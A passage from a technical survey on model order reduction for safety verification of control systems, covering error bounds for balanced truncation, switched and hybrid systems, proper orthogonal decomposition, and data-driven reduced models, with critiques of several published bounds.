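satisfies both conditions with δ = 0.3. If the mismatch starts at no more than 0.1 and x₂ at no more than 0.2 in size, the outputs stay within 0.3 of each other, even if both grow without limit.

The correction can change the input by up to 0.2, so the reachable set of the reduced model has to cover a wider range of inputs, from −1.2 to 1.2. Some of these inputs have no counterpart in the original system, so this V can be used to prove that the system is safe but not that it is unsafe.

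Reduced models with their own inputs predate this method. Han and Krogh describe work by Pappas and Herbert Tanner on "continuous abstractions", whose outputs match the full model's exactly but whose inputs may differ. In 2004, Han and Krogh considered these abstractions better suited to designing controllers in layers than to verification.

### A throttle with seven state variables

Han and Krogh tested their procedure on the previous section's electronic throttle, which regulates the air flow into a car engine. The outputs are the throttle angle and its rate of change, and a controller switches between two modes. Each state variable starts within 0.005 of zero. The angle must enter the band from 0.95 to 1.05 within 0.2 seconds and never overshoot it.

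They reduced the model by balanced truncation and computed error bounds from the stacked system for this period:

| States kept | A priori bound | Computed bound, angle | Computed bound, rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0069 | 0.00000043 | 0.00000045 |
| 5 | 0.1116 | 0.00318 | 0.000302 |
| 4 | 0.7478 | 0.0478 | 0.00534 |

The target band extends only 0.05 to either side of 1, so narrowing it by the a priori bound for five states would leave no allowable range for the reduced model's output. The computed bound narrows the band only slightly, to between 0.953 and 1.047, and Han and Krogh used it to verify both requirements from the five-state model.

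A four-state model is unsuitable because its computed error bound of 0.0478 would leave a band only 0.0044 wide, and because it can switch modes where the original does not. This example needs a computed error bound because the a priori bound would allow removing only one state.

### The larger benchmarks

Tran and colleagues applied the procedure to systems with up to 1,006 state variables. They used SpaceEx on a laptop, covered the first 20 seconds of each system's behavior and stopped any run after two hours. The table gives the smallest reduced model they tried for each system.

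| Model | States | Full model | States kept | Reachable set of reduced model | Reduction and error bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two motors | 8 | 27 s | 4 | 16.7 s | 0.9 s | 17.6 s |
| Helicopter | 28 | 287 s | 10 | 68 s | 13 s | 81 s |
| Building | 48 | 893 s | 6 | 19.5 s | 24 s | 43.5 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | over 2 hours | 6 | 31.9 s | 370 s | 401.9 s |
| Space station | 270 | over 2 hours | 10 | 72.8 s | 12 s | 84.8 s |
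| FOM | 1,006 | over 2 hours | 10 | 34.8 s | 48 s | 82.8 s |

The reductions made SpaceEx much faster, and for the partial differential equation, most of the remaining time was spent computing the error bound. For the space station and FOM, computing the error bound took the same time as computing the purely theoretical bound. The totals therefore seem to leave out the simulation of e₂, although the proof for the space station relies on it.

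The times for the full models depend heavily on the settings. Tran, Nguyen and Johnson (2017) list the same times in *Large-Scale Linear Systems from Order-Reduction*, where they used a time step of 0.001 for every system. They note that better-chosen parameters might have made the full models feasible.

Bak and Duggirala soon showed that another method could handle them. Their tool Hylaa checked the full space station model in 3 to 99 seconds, depending on the time step, and FOM in 30 seconds to 49 minutes. These checks were easier in that they covered only separate instants and assumed that each input stayed constant over time.

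For the building, the computation is also fast but does not prove safety. The unsafe region begins at an output of 0.008, and the mixed error bound for the six-state model is 0.012, so the tightened property requires the reduced output to stay below −0.004 at all times. But Bak and Duggirala found that the full model's output reaches 0.004 after 0.07 seconds. According to the simulation from corners, the reduced output is within 0.0058 of the full model's, so at that moment it is at least −0.0018, which violates the tightened limit. The check must therefore be inconclusive, as it must for the 15-state and 25-state models, whose mixed bounds are 0.013.

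FOM is in a better position because its output only has to stay below 45. Even after subtracting the theoretical error bound of 3.5, the limit for the reduced model is 41.5.

### Testing the space station proof

In the space station proof, the theoretical error bound of 1.7 is 3,400 times the limit of 0.0005 on the third output. Tran and colleagues therefore kept the theoretical bound on e₁ but replaced the bound on e₂ with simulated values of 0.000024, 0.000056 and 0.00009 for the three outputs. With the resulting totals, they used SpaceEx to verify that the ten-state model satisfies the tightened property, and concluded that the full model is safe.

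A simulation has numerical errors, so the simulated bound may be lower than the true one. Tran and colleagues propose enlarging the simulated values by a percentage γ, which they assume exceeds the numerical error. They do not prove this assumption for any benchmark. Their totals for the space station equal, after rounding, the plain sums of the two parts, so they include no visible allowance for numerical error.

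Their own figures are a further reason for doubt. The a priori bound on e₂ is 1.7 for ten states and 0.47 for 25, and the difference comes from the singular values σ₁₁ to σ₂₅. The weights of these values add up to 1,050 in the formula with the constant 2, so the largest value, σ₁₁, must be at least 0.0011.

Glover's lower limit then implies that the error of every ten-state model has an energy gain of at least 0.0011. But if the simulated bounds held for all time and for all inputs of size at most 1, the energy gain could be at most the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.00011. The simulated values are therefore at least ten times too small to be bounds of that kind. They might still hold for the 20 seconds and the narrower input ranges of this benchmark, but the paper does not prove this.

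Later work casts doubt on the conclusion. Althoff, Bak and colleagues (2018), in *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, used the same model in a competition among verification tools and distinguished two cases. If each input is uncertain but constant, they treat the band of ±0.0005 as safe. If the inputs may vary freely within their ranges, as the method of Tran and colleagues allows, they treat this band as violated and ±0.0007 as safe. They describe the violation as an assumption because most of the tools could not produce a trajectory that leaves the band.

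The choice of band may explain the disagreement. The benchmarks' creators told Bak and Duggirala that they had chosen the safety limits from a finite number of simulations with constant inputs. An input that varies in step with a vibration can make a lightly damped structure swing much further than any constant input can. If the competition's classification is right, the proof must contain an error for varying inputs, most likely in the simulated bound.

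Simulated limits were also wrong for another benchmark, a clamped beam. Hylaa showed that the beam reaches its supposedly unreachable unsafe region after about 16 seconds, even with a constant input. The set of starting states has 2⁴⁹ corners, and Bak and Duggirala estimated that simulating all of them would take at least nine million years.

### Verification without reduction

For a linear system that never switches, the calculation that bounds the error can also make the reduced model unnecessary. The weights and impulse responses that limit the output of the stacked system do the same for the full model alone. Suppose each starting variable lies within rⱼ of cⱼ, and a single input lies within ρ of m. The largest possible value of one output at time t is exactly

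Σⱼ (wⱼcⱼ + |wⱼ|rⱼ) + ∫₀ᵗ (g(s)m + |g(s)|ρ) ds,

where the wⱼ are the entries of Ce^(At) and g(s) = Ce^(As)B is the impulse response. Simulating the stacked system requires simulating the full model anyway, so an engineer who can bound the error this way can usually bound the output directly, with no loss from tightening. Modern tools that use support functions do a similar calculation and add a rigorous allowance for what happens between time steps. A reduced model is more useful when the analysis has to propagate whole sets of states, for instance to find where they meet a guard.

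Direct methods have also become very fast. In 2026, Bjørn and colleagues verified the full 270-state space station model for the ±0.0007 band, with freely varying inputs, in 0.33 seconds. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025) lists 94 seconds for the tool CORA on a beam model with 2,000 state variables and a varying load.

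## Reducing systems that switch between modes

The error bounds discussed so far apply to a single set of linear equations, and switching can invalidate them. How much of the error guarantee can be recovered depends on what triggers the switches.

In *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems*, Petreczky, Wisniewski and Leth (2013) distinguish external switching from state-dependent switching. In external switching, something outside the system, such as an operator or a timetable, chooses the mode. In state-dependent switching, the system's own state determines the mode, as in the thermostat. When switching is external, the full and reduced models switch at the same instants, and several theorems bound the error. When switching depends on the state, a small output error can make one model switch when the other does not, and the two may then diverge.

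### Why reducing each mode separately fails

A switched linear system has its own matrices for each mode q:

x' = A_q x + B_q u,  y = C_q x.

The obvious approach is to reduce each mode separately. Each mode then has its own reduced coordinates, so the reduced model needs a reset at every switch, even if the original state does not jump. Suppose a reduced state xᵣ in mode i stands for the full state Vᵢxᵣ, and the matrix Wⱼᵀ turns a full state into a reduced state of mode j, with WⱼᵀVⱼ equal to the identity. If K is the original reset from mode i to mode j, the reduced reset is WⱼᵀKVᵢ, which reconstructs a full state, applies K and projects the result. *Balancing-based model reduction for output-constrained optimal control of switched linear systems* (Kartmann, Manucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general form of this formula.

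Even with the right reset, the error can be large. *Model Reduction for Linear Systems with Low-Rank Switching* (Schulze and Unger) shows this with an electrical circuit that has two state variables and a switchable inductance. In the second mode, the input can drive the state in only one direction. Removing the other direction doesn't change the relationship between input and output in that mode, so the reduction appears error-free.

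The first mode, however, can drive the state in both directions. Suppose it brings the system to the state (ξ, 2ξ) at time 1, when the circuit switches and the input stops. The reduced state in the second mode is 2x₁ − x₂, which is zero here, so the reduced output stays at zero. The true output is 2ξ just after the switch and still 0.37ξ at time 2. The errors of the separate modes are both zero, but ξ can be any number, so no bound built from those errors can hold.

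The final state of one mode acts as the starting state of the next, but balanced truncation of a single mode ignores starting states. This matters even when the switching times are known in advance, as in the periodically switched systems that Tran and colleagues' method covers. A proof can treat each interval between switches as a new problem, but it then needs a set that contains the full state at every switch, which a bound on the output error does not provide.

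### Gramians shared by all modes

Petreczky and colleagues analyze a method that uses the same two Gramians, P and Q, for every mode. A single matrix cannot usually solve the Lyapunov equations of several modes at once, so the method replaces them with inequalities:

A_q P + P A_qᵀ + B_q B_qᵀ < 0,

A_qᵀ Q + Q A_q + C_qᵀ C_q < 0  for every mode q.

Here "< 0" means that the matrix is negative definite, so vᵀMv < 0 for a matrix M and every nonzero vector v. One change of coordinates then balances every mode, and all modes share the same singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. Reduction deletes the same coordinates in every mode, so the reduced model needs no new resets.

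Petreczky and colleagues prove that the classical energy bound carries over. If both models start at zero, then

‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σₖ₊₁ + … + σₙ) ‖u‖

for every input and every external switching signal, however fast. The reduced model also stays stable under arbitrary switching.

For example, the two-state system used for balanced truncation can be given a second mode with the same B and C but with A multiplied by 3, which settles three times as fast. The original Gramians, with 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal, satisfy both modes' inequalities with "at most zero" in place of "below zero", which is enough for the proof. Deleting the second variable in both modes therefore causes an error with an energy gain of at most 0.2, however the system switches.

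The bound is usually looser than this. Shared Gramians are at least as large as each mode's exact Gramians, so their singular values are too. The inequalities also have many solutions, and a poor choice gives a loose bound.

### Linear resets and outside events

Gosea, Petreczky and colleagues (2020), in *Model reduction of linear hybrid systems*, extend the method to systems whose state jumps at a switch. Outside events trigger the switches, and each reset multiplies the state by a fixed matrix M. Every mode has its own pair of Gramians, P_q and Q_q, which satisfy the two inequalities for that mode. For every possible switch from mode p to mode q, they must also satisfy

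MᵀQ_qM ≤ Q_p,  MP_pMᵀ ≤ P_q.

The first condition ensures that a jump cannot increase the limit on future output energy. The second ensures that the state after the jump does not count as harder to reach than the state before it. The algorithm then balances and truncates each mode and reduces the resets by keeping the matching block of each M.

The theorem bounds the energy gain of the error by twice the sum of the discarded singular values over all modes. It requires a zero starting state and quadratic stability, which means that each mode has an energy-like function xᵀR_qx that decreases while the mode is active and does not increase at any reset. It does not require a minimum dwell time, the time the system spends in a mode before switching, so events may even follow one another instantly.

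The proof removes the smallest singular value, β, and tracks the quantity

V = dᵀΛd + β²sᵀΛ⁻¹s,

where Λ is the diagonal Gramian of the current mode, d is the difference between the full and reduced states, and s is their sum. The reduced state has a zero in place of the missing coordinate. Between switches, V grows no faster than 4β²|u|² − |y − yᵣ|², and the conditions on the resets prevent it from rising at a switch. Since V starts at zero and cannot be negative, the total error energy is at most 4β² times the input energy. Repeating the step gives the full bound. If several modes have the same smallest value, one step removes it from all of them, so it counts only once.

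The same argument also bounds the error at each instant, which matters for guards. Since dᵀΛd never exceeds V, removing one value gives an error in a single output of at most 2β√(CΛ⁻¹Cᵀ) times the square root of the input energy so far, where C belongs to the current mode. In the two-mode example, the bound is 0.66√T after time T with an input of size at most 1. This is about twice the 0.31√T that the H₂ norm gave without switching, but it holds for any external switching between the two modes.

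### When shared Gramians do not exist

Shared Gramians exist exactly when a single function xᵀRx decreases in every mode. If there is such an R, a large enough multiple of it satisfies the inequality for Q, and a large enough multiple of R⁻¹ satisfies the one for P. Stability of each mode on its own is not enough. Consider two modes without input:

Mode 1: x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂,  x₂' = −4x₁ − 0.1x₂

Mode 2: x₁' = −0.1x₁ + 4x₂,  x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

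In either mode alone, the state spirals in to zero. But if the state starts at (1, 0), it reaches (0, −1.85) after 0.79 time units in mode 1, then (−3.42, 0) after another 0.79 in mode 2. Repeating this pattern makes the state grow without limit, so no shared Gramians exist.

The 2020 method does not help with this pair. If the state does not jump and the system can switch in both directions, the conditions on the resets require Q₁ ≤ Q₂ and Q₂ ≤ Q₁, so the two matrices must be equal. Separate Gramians give more freedom when switches go only one way, for example in a spacecraft that switches from approach to docking and never switches back.

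The fallback is to restrict how often the system may switch. *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems* (Gosea, Petreczky and colleagues, 2017) computes a separate pair of Gramians for each mode from coupled Lyapunov equations and assumes a minimum dwell time. In the example, each visit to a mode would at most double the length of the state without decay, and the decay halves it over 7 time units. A dwell time of 7 therefore makes the pair of modes stable. But the guarantee then covers only slow switching, and relying on it requires a proof that the real system never switches faster.

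Shared Gramians are also hard to compute. For a system with 1,006 variables, each one has over half a million independent entries. Kartmann and colleagues describe coupled matrix inequalities as computationally infeasible for large systems. They instead use piecewise balanced reduction, which builds the reduced model from approximate solutions of generalized Lyapunov equations and provides an a posteriori error estimate. The amount of computation needed to evaluate the estimate depends on the system.

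Schulze and Unger avoid the inequalities when switching changes only a small part of the system. In their example, a door opens or closes between two heated rooms, which affects only the few equations near the door. They treat the differences between modes as extra inputs and outputs of one unswitched system, reduce this system by standard methods and then restore the switching as feedback. Their error bound requires a small-gain condition: a disturbance must shrink when it travels once round the feedback loop. When switching affects more equations, the unswitched system needs more inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to reduce.

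### When the state decides

All these results require the original and reduced models to switch together. Schulze and Unger give an example where they don't, in which the original system's output is always 1 + p times that of the reduced model, for a small positive p. The input is 1 until time 1 and zero afterwards, so the reduced output peaks at 0.632 and the original output at 0.632(1 + p). The switching threshold is halfway between the two peaks, at 0.632(1 + p/2), so only the original system reaches it.

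For p = 0.05, the outputs differ by at most 0.032 before any switch. The full model reaches the threshold at about time 0.96 and switches, but the reduced model never does. The same happens for every positive p, so a more accurate reduced model does not solve the problem. The second mode can have any dynamics, so the error can be arbitrarily large after the full model switches. Schulze and Unger conclude that no general error bound is possible when switching depends on the state or output.

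The example depends on the output only just reaching the threshold. If the output instead crosses it at a speed of at least v, an output error of δ shifts the switch by at most about δ/v, so the models are in different modes only briefly. Even in the example, a sound proof may still be possible, because a tool can follow both the case where the system switches and the case where it does not.

### The throttle's false transition

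In Han and Krogh's electronic throttle, the same linear equations describe the physical system in both modes, and only the controller's signal changes. One reduction therefore works for both modes, and the reduced state carries over unchanged at a switch. The controller samples the outputs every 20 milliseconds and sets a signal to 1 or −1 according to the sign of one of them. The bound from the stacked error system requires the full and reduced models to receive the same input, so it applies only while the controller makes the same choices for both.

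Han and Krogh computed the reachable sets of the full model and the five-state model at the sampling instants and found that the signs of the rates of change agreed, so the five-state model keeps the full model's sequence of switches. In the four-state model, the reachable set at the fourth sampling instant contains both positive and negative rates of change. This model can therefore switch at the next step, although the full model cannot, so Han and Krogh rejected it as a poor approximation.

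Their test needs the reachable set of the full model, which is feasible to compute for seven variables, but for a thousand it is the computation that reduction is meant to avoid. A sufficient test can use the reduced model alone. It requires every reachable value of the reduced model's deciding output to be further from zero than the error bound at each sampling instant. If the controller has made the same choices for both models so far, the bound is valid, so the full model's output has the same sign as the reduced model's and the next choice is also the same. The same argument then applies at the next sample.

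### Enlarging the guards

When the reduced output comes too close to the switching line for this test, a sound analysis has to follow every switch that the original might make. For a guard of the form a₁y₁ + … + aₚyₚ ≥ b, the margin m is the same as for a safety property, |a₁|δ₁ + … + |aₚ|δₚ, and the enlarged guard is

a₁yᵣ₁ + … + aₚyᵣₚ ≥ b − m.

The invariants need the same margin. If the guard alone were enlarged, the reduced model might be forced to leave a mode while the original could still stay in it.

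Suppose a reduced model of the room computes the temperature in the thermostat example, with an error of up to 0.2 degrees. The heater may now come on below 19.2 degrees instead of 19, and must come on by 17.8 instead of 18. In the first cooling phase, the switch can now happen between 0.41 and 1.17 time units, instead of between 0.51 and 1.05.

This is sound for a system like the throttle because the reduced model, given the input signal from any behavior of the original, produces outputs within the error bound of the original outputs. Whenever the original switches, the reduced output satisfies the enlarged guard, and whenever the original stays in a mode, the reduced output satisfies the enlarged invariant. The reduced model can therefore make the same switches at the same times. Its reachable outputs, enlarged once more by the error bound, contain all outputs of the original. If the control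 signal depends on the exact output and not just on the mode, the analysis also has to allow every signal that an output within the error bound could produce.

Systems whose equations change between modes need an error bound that holds at every instant, for every sequence of switches that the enlarged guards allow, and from every allowed starting state. The energy bounds for switched systems are not enough, because they allow brief large errors that can trigger a guard and they assume a zero initial state. One option is a single simulation function that satisfies its conditions in every mode and does not increase at any switch. The outputs then stay within the chosen precision as long as both models make the same switches. But such a function may not exist, and finding one for a large system again means solving large matrix inequalities.

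Enlarged guards also create more branches. The throttle's controller takes ten samples in 0.2 seconds, so if the sign were uncertain at every sample, the tool would have to follow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. Removing more state variables makes each set faster to compute, but it increases the error, which makes more switches uncertain. If any of the extra branches enter the forbidden region although the original system never would, the check is inconclusive.

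### Choosing the switches with the reduced model

An engineer who is still designing the controller can avoid the ambiguity. *Guaranteed control of switched control systems using model order reduction* (Le Coënt, de Vuyst and colleagues, 2015) covers systems whose controller chooses from a finite list of constant inputs at each time step. Its algorithm takes a box of states and looks for a short sequence of inputs that returns the whole box to an allowed region and brings the output into a target region. If it finds none, it cuts the box in half along every dimension and tries again on the pieces. Since n dimensions give 2ⁿ pieces, the method typically becomes intractable at about 15 variables, so the paper applies it to a reduced model.

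In the offline version, the reduced model determines the whole sequence of inputs, which the controller then applies to the full system. The error bound is valid because the switching does not depend on the full system's state. Le Coënt and colleagues prove that the full output keeps returning to the target region, enlarged by the error bound, within a fixed number of steps. In the online version, the controller uses the actual full state to choose each new sequence. This requires a second bound on how far the projected full state can drift from the reduced state during a sequence, and the algorithm must leave room for this drift inside the allowed region.

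Analyzing a given state-dependent system remains harder. Niu, Scarciotti and Astolfi (2026), in *Interconnection-based Model Reduction for Linear Hybrid Systems*, describe model reduction for hybrid systems as an open problem. They extend moment matching to linear systems with jumps and construct reduced models whose long-run output exactly matches the original's for a chosen family of input signals. The original must be stable, with a minimum and a maximum time between jumps. Its state may determine when it jumps, but the reduced model must jump at the same times. Matching the long-run output for the chosen signals is not enough for a safety proof, which must cover all allowed inputs and the time before the system settles.

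## Reducing nonlinear systems and systems known only from data

Balanced truncation relies on linearity, because two matrices can describe every response only if responses add. For a nonlinear system, engineers usually choose the reduced coordinates from simulated runs. If the equations are unknown, they have to build the reduced model from recordings. Both approaches start from a finite number of trajectories, but a safety proof has to cover every allowed trajectory.

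### Proper orthogonal decomposition

The usual method for nonlinear systems is proper orthogonal decomposition, which *Model Order Reduction by Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2019) describes as one of the most successful. For a system x' = f(x, u) with n state variables, it has four steps:

1. Simulate the full model for several starting states, inputs or parameter values, and record the state at many instants. Each recorded state is a snapshot.
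2. Put the snapshots side by side in a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the snapshots' total squared size each one accounts for.
3. Keep the first r directions as the columns of a matrix V.
4. Replace x by Vc, where c has only r entries, and project the equations onto the kept directions: c' = Vᵀf(Vc, u).

If s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the snapshot matrix, the squared distances between the snapshots and their projections add up to sᵣ₊₁² + sᵣ₊₂² + …, and no other choice of r directions gives a smaller sum.

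This result concerns only the recorded states. For example, if every simulated run of the system x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂, x₂' = −x₂ starts with x₂ = 0, all snapshots lie on the x₁ axis. One direction then reproduces them exactly, and the reduced model is c' = −c. If a new run starts at (0, 0.01), the reduced model stays at zero, but x₁ rises to 0.37 after one time unit.

More varied runs may not solve the problem. Even if some started with x₂ = 0.01, that variable would account for only a tiny share of the snapshots' total size, and a reduction to one direction would still largely ignore it. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, explain that this often happens in fluid flows whose neighboring layers move at different speeds, because disturbances with very little energy can strongly influence such flows. For flow through a channel, *Modeling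 of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2007) reports that a model with the first nine directions behaved almost exactly like one with the first three. The important directions ranked lower, and the researchers found a good small model only after examining the directions individually.

Otto and colleagues therefore weigh both how much the state varies in each direction and how sensitive later outputs are to it. They measure each with an average over sampled trajectories, and these two averages replace the two Gramians of balanced truncation. The method is practical for a simulated jet with 100,000 state variables. However, its error bound limits the mean squared error over a probability distribution of states, which has to be Gaussian for each input. The bound also applies to the best possible prediction from the kept coordinates, and an actual reduced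 model may do worse.

### From a residual to a trajectory bound

A bound for unseen trajectories has to use the equations. Let x̂ = Vc be the full-size state that the reduced model predicts. This state usually does not satisfy the original equations exactly. The residual is the mismatch x̂' − f(x̂, u), which a program can compute without simulating the full model.

How a small residual affects the trajectory depends on whether the system amplifies errors. Let μ be a number for which

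(a − b)·(f(a, u) − f(b, u)) ≤ μ|a − b|²

for all states a and b in the region of interest and all allowed inputs. If the residual never exceeds ε in size and the initial error is e₀, then

|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ e^(μt)e₀ + ε(e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

If μ is negative, the system is contracting, which means any two trajectories with the same input approach each other. The error then never exceeds e₀ + ε/|μ|. If μ is positive, the bound grows exponentially. With no initial error and a residual of at most 0.001, the bound stays below 0.001 for μ = −1, but reaches 22 after ten time units for μ = 1.

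Many proofs instead use an ordinary Lipschitz constant L, which satisfies |f(a, u) − f(b, u)| ≤ L|a − b|. L is often easier to find, but it does not distinguish growth from decay. For x' = −5x, μ is −5 and L is 5. With the same residual, the bound after ten time units is 0.0002 with μ and about 10¹⁸ with L.

In a safety proof, ε has to bound the residual at every state the reduced model can reach. A bound that holds only along the simulated runs would bring back the original problem.

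### Choosing the dimension from the error bound

Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, use a bound of this kind to decide how many coordinates a controller needs at each moment. Their controller repeatedly predicts a few steps ahead, chooses a sequence of inputs, applies the first one and predicts again. It measures the full state each time and computes the first step with the full model, so it knows the reduced model's first error r₁ exactly. Later errors satisfy

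rⱼ₊₁ = ρrⱼ + δⱼ,

where rⱼ is the error limit after j steps, δⱼ limits the residual of the next step, and ρ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states.

The test system has 160 variables, and its state must stay within distance 1 of the origin. The factor ρ is 1.215, so over a six-step prediction the first error grows by a factor of at most 2.65. Over 50 steps this bound would be about 14,000, so the method is practical only for short predictions.

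The controller starts with the number of coordinates that a performance criterion suggests, which was always one in the experiment. It adds coordinates until the predicted path, with the error limit as a margin, stays safe and ends in a region where a simple backup controller can take over. It needed up to 32 coordinates near the safety limit and fewer afterward. A controller that used one coordinate without checking the error repeatedly left the safe region.

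Adding a coordinate sometimes increased the error limit, so the controller has to check each size separately. Even with this search, a typical update was faster than with a fixed 32-coordinate model or the full model. The safety proof assumes that the full model is exact and there are no disturbances.

### Reaction–diffusion equations

In Ouchdiri, Maghenem and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems*, the original system has infinitely many state variables. Its state is a function u(x, t), such as the concentration of a chemical at each point x of an interval. The concentration spreads by diffusion and changes by a local reaction:

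∂u/∂t = d(p) ∂²u/∂x² + f(u; p).

The parameter p is an unknown constant in a given set, and nothing flows through the ends of the interval. The reachable set at time t contains the solutions for all allowed values of p.

The proof assumes that the diffusion coefficient d stays between two positive limits. It also assumes that the reaction never pushes u below 0 or above some value M, so every solution stays in that range. Finally, the reaction and the starting profile must be sums of fixed smooth functions, with coefficients that depend on p without sudden changes.

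In the first stage, the finite element method divides the interval by a grid of points and represents u by its values at those points, joined by straight lines. This gives a large but finite set of ordinary differential equations. A textbook theorem bounds the error by ε_h for all times up to T and all parameters.

The second stage applies proper orthogonal decomposition. Ouchdiri and colleagues simulate the grid model for a sample of parameter values and include rates of change among the snapshots. For each p, they prove that the squared reduction error is at most C₀E(p), where E(p) measures how far the solution and its rate of change lie outside the kept directions, and

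C₀ = 2 + 2e^((2μ+1)T)(1 + L²T).

Here L and μ are the two constants of the reaction f. To cover parameters that nobody simulated, they prove that E(p) changes by at most C₂ times the distance between two parameter values. If every allowed p lies within a distance h_P of a sampled one, the reduction error is at most ε_r for all parameters, where

ε_r² = C₀[C₁(sᵣ₊₁² + sᵣ₊₂² + …) + C₂h_P].

The discarded singular values account for the error at the simulated parameters, and the last term accounts for the error at parameters between them. The formula also requires short enough time steps between snapshots.

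In the third stage, the tool CORA computes an over-approximation that extends at most η beyond the reduced model's reachable set. Enlarging this over-approximation by ε_h + ε_r gives a set that contains every solution of the original equation and extends at most 2ε_h + 2ε_r + η beyond the true reachable set.

Ouchdiri and colleagues tried the method on two equations, with 100 grid points and T = 1. In the Allen–Cahn equation, the reaction term is u(1 − u)(u − p₁), where p₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the diffusion coefficient is between 0.08 and 0.12. In the logistic equation, the reaction term is p₁u(1 − u), where p₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the height of the starting profile is also uncertain. They used CORA to analyze 16 parts of the parameter set separately. The table gives the reported errors at the final time.

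| Equation | Directions kept | Grid error ε_h | Reduction error ε_r | Reachability error η | CORA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 2 | 0.00017 | 0.00073 | 0.00031 | 186 s |
| Logistic | 6 | 0.00028 | 0.0029 | 0.0049 | 700 s |

If these numbers are right, the computed set for the Allen–Cahn equation therefore extends at most 0.0021 beyond the true one. The numbers measure the root-mean-square error over the interval, so they do not limit the error at any single point. Similarly, the energy bound for balanced truncation does not limit the error at any single instant.

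The reduction error of 0.00073 reported for the Allen–Cahn example cannot come from the paper's explicit formula. C₀ is about 15.7, the paper's expression for C₂ gives at least 230, and h_P is 0.029. With these values, the formula gives an ε_r above 10, although the solution itself never exceeds 1. For the formula to give 0.00073, every parameter value would have to lie within about 10⁻¹⁰ of a simulated one. The paper does not explain where the smaller value comes from. All 200 test trajectories stayed inside the computed sets, but this does not prove that every trajectory would. The theorem may well be sound, but the published sets need a sharper calculation to support them.

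The bound also weakens over longer times. The factor √C₀ is about 4 for T = 1 and about 7,100 for T = 10. Part of this growth is avoidable in principle, because the proof does not use the fact that diffusion damps the error.

### Moving fronts

In both examples a few directions are enough because the starting profiles are smooth and diffusion keeps them smooth. A sharp moving front is much harder to reduce. Suppose u is 1 to the left of a point a and 0 to the right, and a is equally likely to be anywhere on an interval of length 1. The best r directions then leave a root-mean-square error of about 0.32/√r, so an error of 0.1 takes 10 directions, 0.01 takes about 1,000 and 0.001 takes about 100,000.

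The Kolmogorov r-width of a set of states is the smallest worst-case error that any r-dimensional linear space can achieve. It is at least as large as the average error above, so for sharp fronts it falls very slowly as r grows. This limits every method that represents states as combinations of r fixed directions, however good the snapshots are and however the directions are chosen.

A nonlinear encoding can describe the same front with one number, its position. An autoencoder learns such an encoding from snapshots, using two neural networks: an encoder that turns the state into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the state from them. It can fit moving fronts with far fewer coordinates than a linear method, but Otto and colleagues point out that autoencoders, too, often discard small variations that the system is sensitive to.

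Certifying the result is also harder. If D is the decoder, D' its derivative, and z the reduced state, the residual is D'(z)z' − f(D(z), u). A proof has to bound this expression for every z the reduced model can reach, and for a neural network such bounds are loose or take a lot of computation. Asadi and Sharma's theory allows a nonlinear decoder, but their example uses a linear one, so the residual is a fixed matrix times a short list of known terms.

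With the sharp front, small errors in the code can also cause much larger errors in the state. Moving the front by 0.0001 changes the state by 0.01 in the root-mean-square sense, and moving it by 0.000001 changes the state by 0.001. The ratio of the change in state to the distance moved has no upper limit, so this decoder has no Lipschitz constant to use in a bound.

### Reduced models from recordings

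If the equations are unknown, an engineer can first estimate them and then reduce the estimated model. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (Samari, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) combines the two steps for linear systems x' = Ax + Bu with unknown A and B. The method uses two trajectories recorded from the same starting state, one with a varying input and one with zero input. From these it computes a reduced model, a rule that translates the reduced model's inputs into inputs for the real system, and a simulation function that bounds the distance between the two systems' outputs.

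The method assumes that all state variables and their rates of change can be measured without noise. The zero-input recording then determines A exactly if it contains enough independent states, and the other recording determines how the inputs act. The guarantee is therefore as strong as if the equations were known, but only if the measurements are ideal.

In the largest example, Samari and colleagues used 48 samples to reduce a system with 25 variables to two, and reported an error bound of 0.8609. They designed a controller for the reduced model that steers two of the original variables into a target region while avoiding obstacles, and it succeeded in 20 simulated runs. The bound does not prove that the controller will always succeed, because the target is one unit wide in the first variable, and shrinking it by 0.8609 from both sides to allow for the error leaves no target region.

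The bound itself is also doubtful. The simulation function V satisfies

α|y − yᵣ|² ≤ V and V' ≤ −κV + ρ|uᵣ|²,

where α, κ and ρ are positive constants and uᵣ is the input of the reduced model. If V starts at zero and |uᵣ| never exceeds U, V never exceeds ρU²/κ, and the distance between the outputs is at most U√(ρ/(ακ)). The paper's formula leaves out the square root. For a motor with five variables, it gives 0.73, while the correct formula gives 2.70 with the same constants. The paper does not list the constants for the 25-variable system, but there the correct bound is larger than 0.8609 whenever U is.

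The paper left nonlinear systems to future work, and Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data*, took them up a few months later. This version needs only one recording, allows noise and has the square root in the right place. It builds a linear reduced model, which makes controllers easier to design. The user supplies a list of nonlinear terms that may occur in the equations and a limit on the total noise energy. The bound becomes

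|y − yᵣ| ≤ √(V₀/α + (ρU² + η)/(ακ)),

where V₀ is the starting value of V, and η (unrelated to the reachability error above) covers the noise and the nonlinear effects that the input cannot cancel. An extension allows some nonlinear terms to be missing from the list. The test cases include an electronic circuit with 20 state variables.

This bound holds for every trajectory of every system that fits the recording and the assumptions. The recording alone cannot confirm those assumptions. If the real noise is larger than the stated limit, or the equations contain a term that the analysis does not allow for, the bound may be wrong.

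### Guarantees with a stated probability

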